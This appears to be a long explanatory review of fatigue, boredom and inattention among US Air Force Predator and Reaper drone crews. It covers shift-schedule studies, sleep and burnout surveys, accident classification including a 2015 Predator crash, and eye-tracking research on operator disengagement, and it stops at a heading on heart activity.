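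The causes can also reinforce each other. Thompson and colleagues describe a 1998 study of US Army drone crews by Barnes and Matz, who compared 8- to 10-hour flights with 3-hour flights. Crews on the long flights detected fewer targets and reacted more slowly at night, while night duty made no measurable difference on the short flights. This suggests that the early morning impairs performance most in people who have already worked for hours, although crews on the long flights may also have been awake for longer.

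### Predator crews before and after a shift

Thompson and colleagues tested 12 pilots, 13 sensor operators and 3 intelligence staff in April and May 2005, while they supported real missions over Iraq and Afghanistan. The day shift ran from 06:30 to 15:00, the evening shift from 14:30 to 23:00 and the night shift from 22:30 to 07:00. Eight people worked days, nine worked evenings and eleven worked nights. They took the tests before and after a shift but not during it, so the results cannot show at what point their performance changed.

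The main test of alertness lasted ten minutes. Numbers appeared in a small window at random intervals of 1 to 10 seconds, and the person pressed a button as quickly as possible. Average reaction time rose by 10.9 percent over a shift, and it rose most on the night shift. Thompson and colleagues fitted this equation, with times in milliseconds and s equal to 0 for the day shift, 1 for the evening shift and 2 for the night shift:

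after = 33.9 + 0.885 × before + 20.1s

Someone who took 250 milliseconds to respond before work would take about 255 after a day shift, 275 after an evening shift and 295 after a night shift. The steps between shifts are equal because of how the researchers numbered the shifts, so the evening figure is especially uncertain.

Lapses (responses slower than half a second) are more relevant to a missed event than an extra 45 milliseconds of response time. The number of lapses did not rise significantly over the shift, but people finishing an evening shift had fewer than those finishing a day or night shift. Day-shift workers may have done badly because they started early, which cuts sleep short, and finished in mid-afternoon, when alertness often dips.

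Thompson and colleagues attribute the slower reactions to more frequent lapses rather than a general slowing. Their figures fit this poorly because even the fastest tenth of responses slowed by 7.1 percent, although the slowest tenth slowed by 17.8 percent.

The study also cannot separate the effects of time at work, time awake and the body clock. Everyone worked for about eight hours between the two tests, so by the second test they had also been awake eight hours longer and were at a different point in their daily cycle. Comparing the shifts holds time at work roughly constant, but people have often been awake longer before a night shift than before other shifts, so the extra slowing at night could come from the body clock, time awake or both. Testing a group eight hours apart on a day off would have helped to show how much of the decline came from the work.

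### Simulated flying

The pilots also flew a 90-second manoeuvre in a Predator simulator, three times before and three times after a shift. They had to descend 300 feet, speed up by 5 knots and turn through 90 degrees, all at constant rates. After the shift, their altitude errors were about 16 percent smaller and their heading errors hardly changed, but their airspeed errors had almost tripled.

The display probably explains much of the difference. It showed how fast the aircraft was descending and turning, so the pilots only had to keep two indicators on target. It did not show how fast the airspeed was changing, so they had to work that out while doing everything else. Tired pilots may still do well when the display shows them what to correct, but struggle when they have to calculate it themselves. This would matter in an emergency, when a Reaper pilot may have to work out what is wrong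 before acting.

Practice could also have hidden some effects of fatigue, since the pilots had flown the manoeuvre only a few times before. With 12 pilots and no comparison group, the experiment can't show how much they would have improved without working a shift. The manoeuvre was also brief and busy, so it tests how well someone flies after a shift but gives little evidence of whether they would notice something on a screen where little happens.

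### Bored, sleepy or both

Two-thirds of the participants rated their work as at least moderately boring. The share was higher among pilots (92 percent) than among sensor operators (62 percent), perhaps because sensor operators more often have a camera to steer.

Thompson and colleagues also report that crew members who scored higher on a task-boredom questionnaire reacted more slowly. The correlation was 0.43 before the shift and 0.42 after it, and boredom scores did not predict how much a person slowed down during the shift. The more bored crew members were already slower when they arrived, so a dull shift that day could not have caused the difference.

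The questionnaire may explain the correlation. Its score included answers about sleepiness, alertness and concentration, so a sleepy person would also have scored as bored. When participants rated just how bored they were, the correlations with reaction time were 0.16 and 0.11, neither significant. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest link, but it provides little evidence that boredom, as distinct from sleepiness, slowed their reactions.

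### Seven hours in bed

Participants reported sleeping an average of 7.2 hours a day, and motion-sensing watches recorded 7.1 hours for the 19 people with usable data, neither of which is especially short. Thompson and colleagues argue that the sleep was still too poor to restore people, and adjust it for quality to between 4.4 and 5.6 hours. They counted an hour of "moderate" sleep as 40 minutes and an hour of "poor" sleep as 20. Those weights are arbitrary, so the adjusted figures do not measure hours of sleep lost.

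Fifty-four percent of the Predator crew members answered a questionnaire in ways that suggested they might have shift work sleep disorder, a condition in which work hours cause persistent insomnia or sleepiness. The share was 7 percent among crews of AWACS radar aircraft, who also fly long missions and deploy often. The researchers did not examine anyone to confirm the diagnosis. The Predator crews reported much more fatigue than the AWACS crews, but before their shifts they reacted as quickly as rested pilots in another study. The Predator crews may have been able to rouse themselves for a ten-minute test but not for a whole shift, or their reported exhaustion may have had little effect on simple reactions.

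All the pilots and sensor operators were within the Air Force's limits on flying hours over 30 and 90 days, and those who had flown more did not report more fatigue. Such limits don't account for the time of day people fly or whether they can sleep between shifts, so a squadron can stay within them and still have exhausted crews.

### A comparison with mechanics

Thompson and Tvaryanas (2006), in *A Survey of Fatigue in Selected United States Air Force Shift Worker Populations*, compared 31 Predator crew members and 26 Predator mechanics with 54 AWACS crew members and 61 AWACS mechanics. They combined five questionnaires covering aspects of fatigue from poor concentration to emotional exhaustion. The Predator mechanics were no less tired than the Predator crews, which suggests that monotonous watching was not the main reason for the crews' fatigue.

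The Predator squadron was more fatigued on four of the five questionnaires, while crews and mechanics did not differ significantly. Thompson and Tvaryanas suspected a cause that affected the whole squadron, such as a heavy workload or too few people. Monotony may still have tired the crews, but it is unlikely to explain why the mechanics were tired too.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because all 26 Predator mechanics were deployed in Iraq while all the AWACS personnel were at home. The mechanics' fatigue might have come from the deployment. The six deployed Predator crew members reported slightly less fatigue than those in Nevada, but six is far too few to show that deployment makes no difference.

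Hours of sleep, which averaged 6.6 a day, did not predict fatigue in this survey either. Sleep may still matter, because each person gave only one estimate of their usual sleep, and tired people may sleep longer to recover, which would hide the benefit.

Thompson and Tvaryanas also infer that rules on flying and rest may not protect crews from fatigue, because mechanics, who had no such rules, were equally tired. That doesn't follow, since without the rules, crews might have been more tired than the mechanics.

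### A new schedule and the same fatigue

After the 2005 study, the squadron changed its shift schedule. Pilots had been moving to a different shift every week, working five days, taking one off, working five more and taking three off. Under the new schedule, everyone worked six days, took three off and changed shift once a month. The share of days that pilots worked fell from 71 to 67 percent, or about a day and a half less work a month.

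Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues surveyed 37 pilots and 29 sensor operators from the squadron in December 2006 to see whether the change had helped (*A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue in MQ-1 Predator Unmanned Aircraft System Crewmembers*, 2008). They found no improvement on any of the fatigue questionnaires. Crew members slept an average of 6.4 hours a day.

The survey also included the Epworth Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate how likely they are to doze off in eight everyday situations, such as reading or sitting in traffic. Total scores range from 0 to 24, and a score above 10 suggests enough sleepiness to affect work. The crews averaged 10.7, and nearly half scored above 10.

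Tvaryanas and colleagues added a question of their own about the chance of dozing off in the ground control station during "a period of high boredom", and 41 percent of respondents chose moderate or high. The researchers describe this as the likelihood of falling asleep while operating an armed aircraft. The answers do not describe a whole shift, and because boredom or lack of sleep could lead someone to choose a high rating, it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, only 26 percent said they would never doze off during such a period, which is worrying because the job consists largely of them.

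People who had worked shifts for longer were more likely to be above the sleepiness threshold. Each extra month multiplied the odds by about 1.10 after allowing for sleep quality, naps and general fatigue. Over a year, that would more than triple the odds, but the estimate is uncertain and the true yearly increase could be as small as 13 percent. A single survey can't show that shift work caused the sleepiness.

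The new schedule may have made a difference that the survey did not detect. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers could not follow individuals from one year to the next. Respondents had worked shifts for only about 12 months on average, so many had probably never worked the old schedule. Monthly rotation was also slower than the old schedule for pilots but faster for sensor operators, who had previously changed shifts every three months. If pilots had benefited and sensor operators had suffered, the overall average might have stayed the same.

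### What the schedule model compared

Before recommending another change, Tvaryanas and colleagues estimated its effects with a computer model that uses the time of day and a person's recent sleep to predict how effectively they will work. Using sleep data from the 2005 study, they simulated 180 days on each of four schedules. All four had six days on and three off, so the number of nights can be calculated from the schedule.

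| Schedule | Night shifts in 90 days | Most nights in a row | Predicted effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shift every month | 20 | 6 | Higher |
| Two days, two evenings, two nights | 20 | 2 | Lower |
| Always nights, with daytime sleep on days off | 60 | 6 | Higher |
| Always nights, with night-time sleep on days off | 60 | 6 | Lower |

The model showed no difference within each pair of "higher" and "lower" schedules, so the squadron's existing monthly rotation did as well as any alternative.

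The rapid rotation did badly even though nobody worked more than two nights in a row. Scheduling advice generally favours short runs of nights, followed by at least 24 hours off. The model probably rated the monthly schedule higher because that schedule gives the body clock time to adjust. But the model leaves out light, which can prevent full adjustment, so it may rate long runs of nights too highly.

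Permanent night shifts work only if people keep sleeping by day on their days off. That is hard for anyone with a family, and 39 percent of the crew members rarely or never kept their workday sleep times when off duty. The comparison was also somewhat biased against fixed shifts, because the researchers modelled only the people who always worked nights. Colleagues on permanent days would presumably have done better, raising the squadron's average.

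The model has no term for boredom or for hours spent watching an unchanging picture, so a schedule it rates highly could still leave an operator inattentive after an hour.

### Too few crews

Tvaryanas and colleagues concluded that the main problem was a shortage of people, not the shift rotation. The squadron had 6.8 crews for each ground control station, while the Air Force command responsible for it required 12. The squadron could not give people more days off without leaving shifts uncovered.

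One reason for this is that each person works about 20 nights in 90 days whether shifts change every month or every two days. Rotation only changes when those nights fall. Raising the total from 6.8 to 12 crews per station would cut the number to about 11 nights per person, if the squadron kept the same number of crews on duty each night. People could then work fewer nights in a row and have more time to recover after them.

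Tvaryanas and colleagues write that their simulation demonstrated the importance of staffing. Their argument is plausible, but the simulation did not test it, because all four schedules had the same ratio of work to rest. A direct test would have included a schedule that was possible only with 12 crews.

It is also unclear how much more rest the extra staff would have given crews. Working six days on and three off, 4.5 crews could staff one station around the clock if nobody was ever ill, on leave or in training. The requirement of 12 presumably allows for such absences and other duties, but Tvaryanas and colleagues do not break it down. A commander could also use the new crews to fly more aircraft, which would leave everyone as tired as before.

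Suggested measures for a squadron that could not get more people included bright light in the control station at night, somewhere to nap before driving home, and shared transport.

The three studies all drew on the same Predator squadron and used the AWACS crews as their main comparison group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if each had studied a different squadron. A difficult commander, a remote base or an unusually busy year could have affected all of the results.

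### Combat stress is separate from monotony

Later surveys covered many more units. *Facets of Occupational Burnout* (Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas, 2011) surveyed 296 active-duty Predator and Reaper operators from eight squadrons and 130 from four National Guard and Reserve squadrons. It divided burnout into emotional exhaustion, cynicism about work and a low sense of being effective.

Emotional exhaustion was high in 26 percent of active-duty operators and 14 percent of Guard and Reserve operators. Cynicism was high in 16 and 7 percent, respectively. Both groups generally thought their work was effective. This does not rule out boredom, because an operator can believe a mission matters and still find most of its hours dull.

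Operators attributed more of their stress to working conditions than to combat. About half of the active-duty operators, and about half of those in the Guard and Reserve, said that shift work caused a moderate or large part of it. Because these proportions were similar, shift work probably doesn't explain why exhaustion was almost twice as common on active duty. Longer hours may be part of the reason. Ouma and colleagues report that 57 percent of active-duty operators worked more than 50 hours a week, compared with 20 percent in the Guard and Reserve. However, the active-duty percentages add up to 109, and if the other two are correct, the 57 should be nearer 48. The Guard and Reserve operators were also older, and fewer of them worried about their careers or where the Air Force would send them next.

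The finding about combat does not mean that monotony was the main source of stress. Ouma and colleagues did not list uneventful hours as either an operational or a combat stressor. The operational stressors included long hours, frequent shift changes, remote bases, cramped workstations and the strain of monitoring a great deal of visual and auditory information, which is closer to overload than underload. The combat stressors included watching people die on live video and having to decide who was an enemy.

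Combat and monotony would also affect attention differently. An operator who expects to see someone killed may be tense and alert, while one who expects nothing to happen may stop looking. A crew can experience both in one shift, for example by watching a house for ten hours and then firing at someone leaving it. Researchers would not be able to tell which part of the shift caused the crew's stress by asking how stressed they felt at the end.

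Self-reports could understate or overstate symptoms. Military aircrew have a reason to play down symptoms because a serious health problem can stop them from flying, while crews who want shorter hours or more colleagues have a reason to emphasize them. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the risk of underreporting, but commanders encouraged people to take part in this survey to learn what was causing stress, which may have increased the risk of overreporting.

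### Shorter hours did not bring more sleep

*Occupational Health Screenings of U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Drone) Operators* (Chappelle, Swearingen and colleagues, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of 1,094 pilots, sensor operators and mission intelligence coordinators, about half of those invited. Of the respondents, 82 percent worked shifts and 60 percent slept six hours or less before work. If tired people were more likely to answer a survey about health, the true share of short sleepers would be lower.

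Working hours differed widely between the three commands in the survey, but sleep did not.

| Command | Worked more than 50 hours a week | Slept six hours or less before work |
|---|---|---|
| Air Combat Command | 39% | 59% |
| Special Operations Command | 64% | 62% |
| Air National Guard | 22% | 65% |

The Guard had the shortest hours but slightly more people sleeping six hours or less, although Chappelle and colleagues found no reliable difference in sleep between the commands when they analysed all the sleep categories together. Guard members were more likely to have dependents at home, and half changed shifts every month, compared with 31 percent in Air Combat Command. Either could have used up the time freed by shorter hours. Extra staff may therefore do little to improve sleep if the additional time off comes when people can't rest.

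## Inattention and complacency in military drone accidents

Surveys show that many drone crews are tired and find much of the work dull, but they don't show whether fatigue or boredom has caused the loss of an aircraft. For accident reports, investigators can compare the crew's testimony with flight data and intercom recordings. The reports usually establish what the crew missed, but why they missed it is much harder to determine.

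### How an accident report becomes a set of categories

The US armed forces use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to describe the human causes of accidents. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, trace HFACS to the psychologist James Reason's model, in which accidents tend to follow recurrent patterns. In that model, the operator's mistake is usually the last of several failures, some of which began long before the flight.

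HFACS has four levels. Unsafe acts are the crew's errors and rule violations. The errors may be slips in a practised routine (skill-based errors), poor choices (decision errors) or misreadings of the situation (perceptual errors). Preconditions are circumstances that make unsafe acts more likely, such as fatigue, poor teamwork or a confusing display. Unsafe supervision includes sending out a crew that is not ready for the mission. Organizational influences include staffing, budgets and procedures.

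A coder reads the accident report, lists the contributing factors, and matches each one to a code's definition. In the Defense Department's version of the codes, AE105 is an unsafe act in which a crew fails to scan its displays or surroundings properly. Complacency, PC208, is a precondition in the same group as overconfidence. Attention failures form another group of preconditions, which includes channelized attention, or concentrating on one thing and neglecting the rest.

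An accident can have several codes, so the percentages in HFACS studies often add up to more than 100. A code records only that someone judged a factor to be present, not how much the factor raised the risk.

### The early accidents

In *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006), Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to analyze 221 US military drone accidents from 1994 to 2003. They found human factors related to operating the aircraft in 60 percent of the accidents. The share was 79 percent in the Air Force, 62 percent in the Navy and Marine Corps, and 39 percent in the Army.

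Skill-based errors were more common in the Air Force, and violations were more common in the Army. The Air Force's unsafe acts were associated with equipment problems and with "cognitive factors", a group that includes attention failures. That group also covers overloaded crews, so the association does not necessarily support the idea that quiet hours cause accidents.

In *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, Williams (2004) reviewed military drone accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US civil aviation authority. He analysed each type of aircraft separately because their controls differed so much.

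| Aircraft | Accidents | Involving human factors | Most common human-factors issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 47% | Landing errors |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 21% | None stood out |
| Pioneer (Navy) | 239 | 28% | Landing errors |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 67% | Errors in following procedures |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 33% | Mission planning (one accident) |

A pilot standing beside the runway landed the Hunter and the Pioneer by remote control. When the aircraft flew towards the pilot, left and right were reversed. Landing errors, made while pilots were busy controlling the aircraft, accounted for 46 of the Pioneer's 68 human-factors accidents.

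Williams and the 2006 study both found a high share of human factors in Air Force accidents, but their Navy figures differ sharply. Williams put the share at 28 percent for the Pioneer, while the 2006 study put it at 62 percent for the whole service. The two reviews covered different years and used different rules for what to count. Much of Williams's material consisted only of summaries or single sentences, and he relied partly on his own judgement to classify it. Figures that vary this much are a poor basis for claims about crews' states of mind.

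His categories also did not include inattention. He sorted human-factors accidents mainly into problems with alarms, displays, procedures and flying skill, so he would have put an accident in which the crew had stopped watching under one of those headings or under none.

### Reaper accidents since 2015

Most published Reaper accidents involved busy crews. In February 2016, a Reaper crashed about 900 feet short of the runway at Kandahar, Afghanistan, while its pilot practised an approach with a simulated engine failure. According to Air Force Times' *Investigators* (2017), the investigation board cited the pilot's overconfidence and poor awareness of altitude and airspeed.

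Another Reaper pilot set the power too low just after taking over from the launch crew. Air Force Times' *Air Force pilot's checklist distraction led to Reaper crash* reports that he was working through the handover checklist and at first did not notice the stall warnings. The aircraft crashed about two minutes after the handover. Air Combat Command described a takeoff accident in which the pilot missed a checklist step that called for full throttle after starting an automatic takeoff. Thrust dropped when control passed from the automation to the pilot, who responded too late.

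The pattern was similar in September 2023, when a Reaper crashed into the sea in the Middle East. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* attributes the loss to an inexperienced pilot's errors, made worse by an overbearing supervisor. Some losses have little to do with attention. Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* describes a Reaper that crashed in the Mediterranean after its propeller decoupled.

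These cases suggest that procedural errors are still prominent, as they were in the Predator accidents Williams studied. They are not a random sample, however, so they cannot show that quiet-phase accidents are rare. Richardson reached a compatible result in 2025 after coding remotely piloted aircraft accidents from 2008 to 2019. Technical failures were the largest cause overall, but Richardson coded most of the accidents caused by human factors at the level of unsafe acts.

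The share of drone mishaps with human causes shows no sign of a steady trend. For the Army's Shadow drone, it rose from 17 percent to 40 percent in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. Crews were flying fewer hours by then, so lost practice is one possible reason. The share can also rise because fewer aircraft break down, but the rate of less serious Shadow mishaps also nearly doubled.

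### A Predator over cloud

The loss of a Predator on 24 September 2015 did involve a quiet phase. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* gives the sequence of events almost to the second. A crew at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was flying the aircraft over an undisclosed target. The forecast was for clear skies, but cloud 6,000 to 7,000 feet below the aircraft hid the ground, so the crew could not carry out their mission. The mission intelligence coordinator, who worked with the pilot and sensor operator, later said that at such times crews have "free time to talk and banter back and forth".

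The times below are in UTC. It was about two in the morning in Nevada when the aircraft met the cloud.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | The pilot takes control from the previous pilot |
| 08:21:56 | The crew scans the weather with the main camera |
| 08:22:19–08:36:39 | Nobody speaks on the radio or intercom |
| 08:36:39–08:41:38 | The crew chats about music, colleagues and previous postings |
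| 08:43:08–08:56:33 | The pilot and the coordinator discuss other aircraft's missions |
| 08:46:09 | A new sensor operator takes over, after hearing from the last one that the clouds are growing upwards |
| 08:48:38 | The new sensor operator says, "A lot of clouds" |
| 08:56:34 | The crew turns to a new set of mission coordinates |
| 09:01:42 | The sensor operator says the clouds seem to be getting closer |
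| 09:01:46 | The pilot calls for a weather scan |
| 09:01:54 | The camera reaches its forward position as the aircraft enters cloud |

The satellite link faltered at the same moment. Ice formed on the aircraft, whose skin was already below freezing, and turbulence made it hard to control. The pilot tried to turn back and, as the emergency procedure prescribed, switched to manual control, which also turned off the automatic stall protection. Airspeed fell from 80 to 60 knots in seven seconds and the aircraft stalled. At 09:04:01 the control station received one last data sample, which showed that the Predator had lost about 10,000 feet.

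The board president found that the cause was accidental entry into cloud at the same time as the brief loss of the link. The contributing factors he named were bad weather that nobody had forecast, a breakdown in the crew's visual scan, and complacency.

### What the record supports

Solid evidence supports the finding about the scan. Almost 40 minutes passed between the two weather scans. The previous sensor operator saw the clouds growing and told his replacement but not the pilot. The pilot heard the remark about "a lot of clouds" but did not call for a scan until 13 minutes later. The overcast blocked the camera's view of the target, so for much of that time the crew would have lost very little by looking around. The overcast had also shown that the forecast was wrong, which was a reason to check the sky more often.

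Other facts help explain the delay. No rule specified how often crews should scan. The aircraft's nose camera could show the view straight ahead, but the previous sensor operator testified that it was not working properly. The warning "a lot of clouds" was also ambiguous, because everyone already knew about the cloud layer below.

The board president also inferred complacency from the personal conversations and some 15 minutes of silence, and argued that they created an atmosphere that delayed the scan. But silence on the intercom does not establish that nobody was watching. The crew may even have been talking during that time, since at some point the pilot and the previous sensor operator moved their microphones away from their mouths to have a private conversation.

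The timing also fits poorly with the board's argument. The silence ended 25 minutes before the aircraft entered the cloud, and the casual chat ended 20 minutes before. The crew spent the last five minutes on new coordinates, which was part of their job. The recording is consistent with the crew still being relaxed from earlier, but also with the new task having drawn their attention away from the weather.

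The pilot called for a scan four seconds after the sensor operator remarked that the clouds were closer, so the record does not show a slow reaction to a clear warning either. The call came too late, but the report is inconsistent about the timing. Its factual section puts the aircraft in cloud 12 seconds after the sensor operator's remark and 8 seconds after the pilot's call, while its statement of opinion gives 6 and 2 seconds.

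The person who raised the alarm had been on duty for only 15 minutes and had mentioned the clouds twice. The crew's main failure was therefore in communicating and acting on what they had seen. Vigilance experiments test whether a lone observer reports a signal or misses it, so they are of little use for understanding a warning that one person gives and another does not act on.

Fatigue is a competing explanation. The pilot had worked the midnight shift for six weeks and told investigators he was worried about mental fatigue. The sensor operator was flying the first mission after 16 days of leave, had been given two days to adjust to nights, and had reported minor fatigue and a disrupted sleep cycle. The board found that both had received the required rest and saw no evidence that fatigue contributed. But a crew can meet the rest rules and still not be alert at two in the morning, and nobody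 tested this crew's alertness that night.

The choice of codes also matters at the higher levels of HFACS. The operations supervisor, who could follow the crew's video and intercom, was away acting as safety observer for another aircraft. The board found that supervision did not contribute, but a different coder might have listed his absence under supervision and the missing rule on weather scans under organization. The published codes would then have included weaknesses in the system as well as the crew's complacency.

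### When the display is at fault

Accidents caused by poor equipment can look like lapses of attention in the record. In one Hunter accident described by Williams, someone on the ground crew had switched off the autopilot, and the pilot did not notice. No display in the control station showed whether the autopilot was on. Williams also cites a review of the Predator's controls, which found that its alerts did not command attention and that audible warnings were inadequate or missing. In 1996, according to *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, an Air Force advisory board had already identified the human-machine interface as the greatest deficiency in drone design.

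A more recent Reaper accident shows that an attention code can mislead. The pilot had cut off the engine's fuel, but because of earlier malfunctions the display still indicated that the engine was running. The crew tried to climb for another approach without thrust and crashed. Air Combat Command reports that the board blamed pilot error, citing channelized attention and basic airmanship. The crew may well have overlooked other clues, but they were attending to an instrument that was wrong.

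Investigators can test whether complacency caused an error by putting other crews in the same position. They did this after a Reaper's engine failed near Kandahar in November 2015. The crew had missed a high oil pressure reading that would have revealed a failing bearing. When other crews re-created the conditions, they also missed the signs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The U.S. Air Force board concluded that the lack of an audible warning and task saturation (having too much to do at once) had contributed significantly. Without the re-creation, the missed reading could easily have been mistaken for complacency, particularly because the crew was near the end of its shift.

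The published report on the Predator describes no comparable test. Investigators could have given ten other crews the same forecast, overcast and vague remark, then measured how long each waited before its next weather scan. If most had waited as long as the real crew, the lack of a rule would explain the delay better than the crew's attitude would.

### From a missed cue to boredom

The Predator report attributes a late scan to conversation, and the conversation to low workload. It does not mention boredom. Boredom could have played a part, but nobody recorded how the crew felt at the time, and a lively conversation may have been relieving it. The same uncertainty applies to the Northwest pilots who flew past Minneapolis.

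The Defense Department's definition of complacency makes it especially easy to find after an accident. It applies to a crew that feels safer than it is, is unaware of a hazard or disregards it, and pays too little attention to risk. Any crew that misses a hazard is unaware of it, so the code could fit almost every accident that begins with a missed cue, but it would then only restate what happened. Research on automation uses a stricter definition, checking less often than the automation's error rate warrants, which would require investigators to say how often a reasonable crew would have checked.

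Coders also know how the flight ended, so a quarter of an hour of silence that they would ignore in the transcript of a routine night looks ominous in the transcript of a crash. To measure this effect, researchers could cut off the Predator transcript at 09:01:42, mix it with transcripts from uneventful flights, and ask coders which crews were complacent. If the coders could not pick out the crew that crashed, the silence and chat would be poor evidence of what went wrong.

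### The hours without accidents

*Fatigue-related aviation mishaps* (Gaines, Morris and Gunzelmann, 2020) describes an Air Force database of all reportable aviation mishaps since October 1979. *Road to Wings* (2020), a U.S. Air Force training handbook, collects serious Reaper mishaps since 2009. Even with perfect coding, such records would have a larger gap, because they leave out the number of quiet or bored hours in which nothing went wrong. Researchers therefore cannot calculate the mishap rate for such hours from these records alone.

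To compare the danger of quiet and busy hours, one needs the accidents (A) and the flight hours (H) of each kind:

rate ratio = (A_quiet / H_quiet) ÷ (A_busy / H_busy)

The same accident records could mean that quiet hours are safer or more dangerous than busy ones, depending on their share of flight time. Suppose 40 percent of accidents happened in quiet hours. If those hours made up 90 percent of flight time, as the Predator pilot quoted at the start of this account estimated for his own job, the ratio of the accident rate in quiet hours to the rate in busy hours would be (0.4 / 0.9) ÷ (0.6 / 0.1), or 0.07. Busy hours would be more than 13 times as dangerous. If quiet hours made up only 20 percent of flight time, the ratio would be 2.7, making quiet hours more dangerous.

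The Air Force records flight hours, and its lifetime figures from the early 2010s show 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 hours for the Predator and 4.58 for the Reaper. But these rates do not separate overnight surveillance of a house from a crosswind landing. Splitting them by phase of flight would help, although it would not isolate the effect of boredom, because landing is riskier than cruising however alert the crew is.

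A fairer comparison would use only the quiet phase. For each accident in that phase, researchers could choose several uneventful flights with the same type of aircraft, similar weather and the same hour of the shift, then check all the recordings for long silences. A hypothetical study might include 40 accidents, 24 of them preceded by a long silence, and 200 comparison flights. If 120 of the comparison flights also had a long silence, silences would be equally common in both groups and would provide no evidence about risk. If only 60 did, the odds of a long silence would be 3.5 times as high before an accident.

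At the Reaper's rate, collecting 40 mishaps of every kind would take about 870,000 flight hours, and collecting 40 in the quiet phase would take more. Studying smaller events would give an answer sooner. Squadrons could log every alert, weather change and hourly systems check, along with how long the crew took to respond and how many hours they had slept and been on watch. Crews would also have to rate their boredom during the shift, before anyone knew how it would end. Dividing the missed or late responses by all the occasions that called for one would give separate rates for bored and interested crews. Researchers would still need to test whether a crew that is late with a routine check is also more likely to lose an aircraft.

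## Detecting that an operator has stopped paying attention

Crews can rate their own boredom only occasionally, and a missed event reveals lost attention too late. Researchers have therefore looked for earlier signs that an operator is disengaged, meaning that she has stopped paying attention to the task, even if she is still looking at the display. According to Rann and Almor, the US Department of Defense has increasingly invested in real-time measures of disengagement, including eye tracking and recordings of brain activity.

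### Gaps between actions

The easiest signal to collect is the time since the operator last clicked, typed or moved the camera, because software can record it without a sensor on the body. A long gap may mean she has turned to something else, but it may also mean that nothing needed doing or that she was watching closely.

A gap between actions is stronger evidence of inattention when attentive operators act often. Hart's volunteers revised the schedule without a prompt about once every 76 seconds. If they did so at random moments, the chance of ten minutes without a revision would be e^(−600/76), or about 1 in 2,700. For an operator who acts at random moments once an hour on average, the chance of ten minutes without an action is e^(−10/60), or 85 percent. Ten minutes of inactivity would be a strong warning sign in Hart's simulation, but normal for a crew watching one house.

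### Gaze and eyelids

An eye tracker uses cameras, usually with infrared light, to record where the eyes point and how far the lids are open. It can show whether the operator is facing the display and count fixations, when the gaze rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps between them. Fewer saccades and longer fixations suggest that the operator has stopped searching the display. However, the operator may be studying one difficult detail, and a sensor operator who has to watch a door should keep a steady gaze.

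Eyelids are more useful for detecting sleepiness. A common measure, PERCLOS, is the percentage of time, over a minute or more, that the eyes are at least about 80 percent closed. *Physiological Markers of Vigilance Variation in a Supervisory Task* (Maille, Salomone and colleagues, 2022) found that PERCLOS rose during a 30-minute reaction-time test with eight people and during an autopilot-monitoring task with nine others. In the reaction-time test, PERCLOS helped predict slow responses, but the number of blinks did not. Bright light or dry air can also make people narrow their eyes or blink, and a bored but well-rested operator may keep their eyes wide open.

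### Separating a long wait from a long session

In most monitoring experiments, people become disengaged and tired over the same period, so it is hard to tell whether disengagement or tiredness has changed their eye movements. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by mixing short and long waits throughout a 90-minute session.

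Twelve volunteers aged 24 to 31 monitored a simplified aircraft display showing altitude, speed, heading and flap position. The values drifted slightly all the time. Occasionally the autopilot made a larger change that lasted three seconds. The volunteers had to judge whether it went in the same direction as the previous large change and press one of two keys.

The wait between changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. The researchers made longer waits rarer so that people could not infer from a long wait that a change was due. They assumed that longer waits would cause more disengagement, and they divided the session into ten blocks to measure the effect of time on task.

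Reaction times rose by about 2.9 milliseconds for each extra second of waiting. At that rate, people responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after a 92-second wait than after an 8-second one, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.41 seconds. About 90 percent of their answers were correct, and neither the wait nor the time on task clearly affected accuracy. Reactions did not slow over the session and may have become slightly faster.

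The researchers analysed the last four seconds before each change to see what people's eyes did when nothing important was happening. The percentages in this table follow from their statistical estimates, assuming they entered the waiting time in seconds.

| Measure | After a 92-second wait, compared with 8 seconds | In the last block, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| Saccades | 10% fewer | No clear change |
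| Fixations | 9% fewer | No clear change |
| Total time in fixations | 3% longer | 6% shorter |
| Blinks | 17% fewer | 64% more |
| Time spent blinking | No clear change | 22% longer |
| Eyelid opening | No clear change | 2% smaller |

After a long wait, people made fewer fixations but spent slightly more total time fixating, so the average fixation was about 13 percent longer. Blinks became rarer with waiting but more frequent with time on task, which makes them the most useful measure for telling the two apart. The change in eyelid opening is uncertain, since it disappeared when the researchers allowed the effect to differ between people.

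Ficarella and colleagues interpret the first pattern as disengagement and the second as declining vigilance. Waiting and time on task did affect the eyes differently, but nobody asked the volunteers what they were thinking about, so both labels are inferences. Another possible explanation for the slower reactions is that the volunteers had to remember the direction of the previous change, which would be harder after 92 seconds than after 8, even for someone who had paid attention throughout. After the shortest waits, the four-second recording began only one second after the previous change had ended, so people may still have been checking the display because of that change.

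The analysis also left out every change to which a volunteer did not respond, although these are the cases most like an operator missing a person at a door. Ficarella and colleagues put them at about 10 percent of trials, but they analysed 1,533 of a possible 1,824 responses, so 16 percent are missing from the analysis.

The researchers then trained a classifier to predict from eye data whether the next response would be fast or slow. Its best accuracy was 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A working system might do worse, because the researchers had excluded responses of middling speed, which are the hardest to classify. They trained and tested the classifier on different trials from the same person, so its accuracy with new people is unknown.

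### Heart activity

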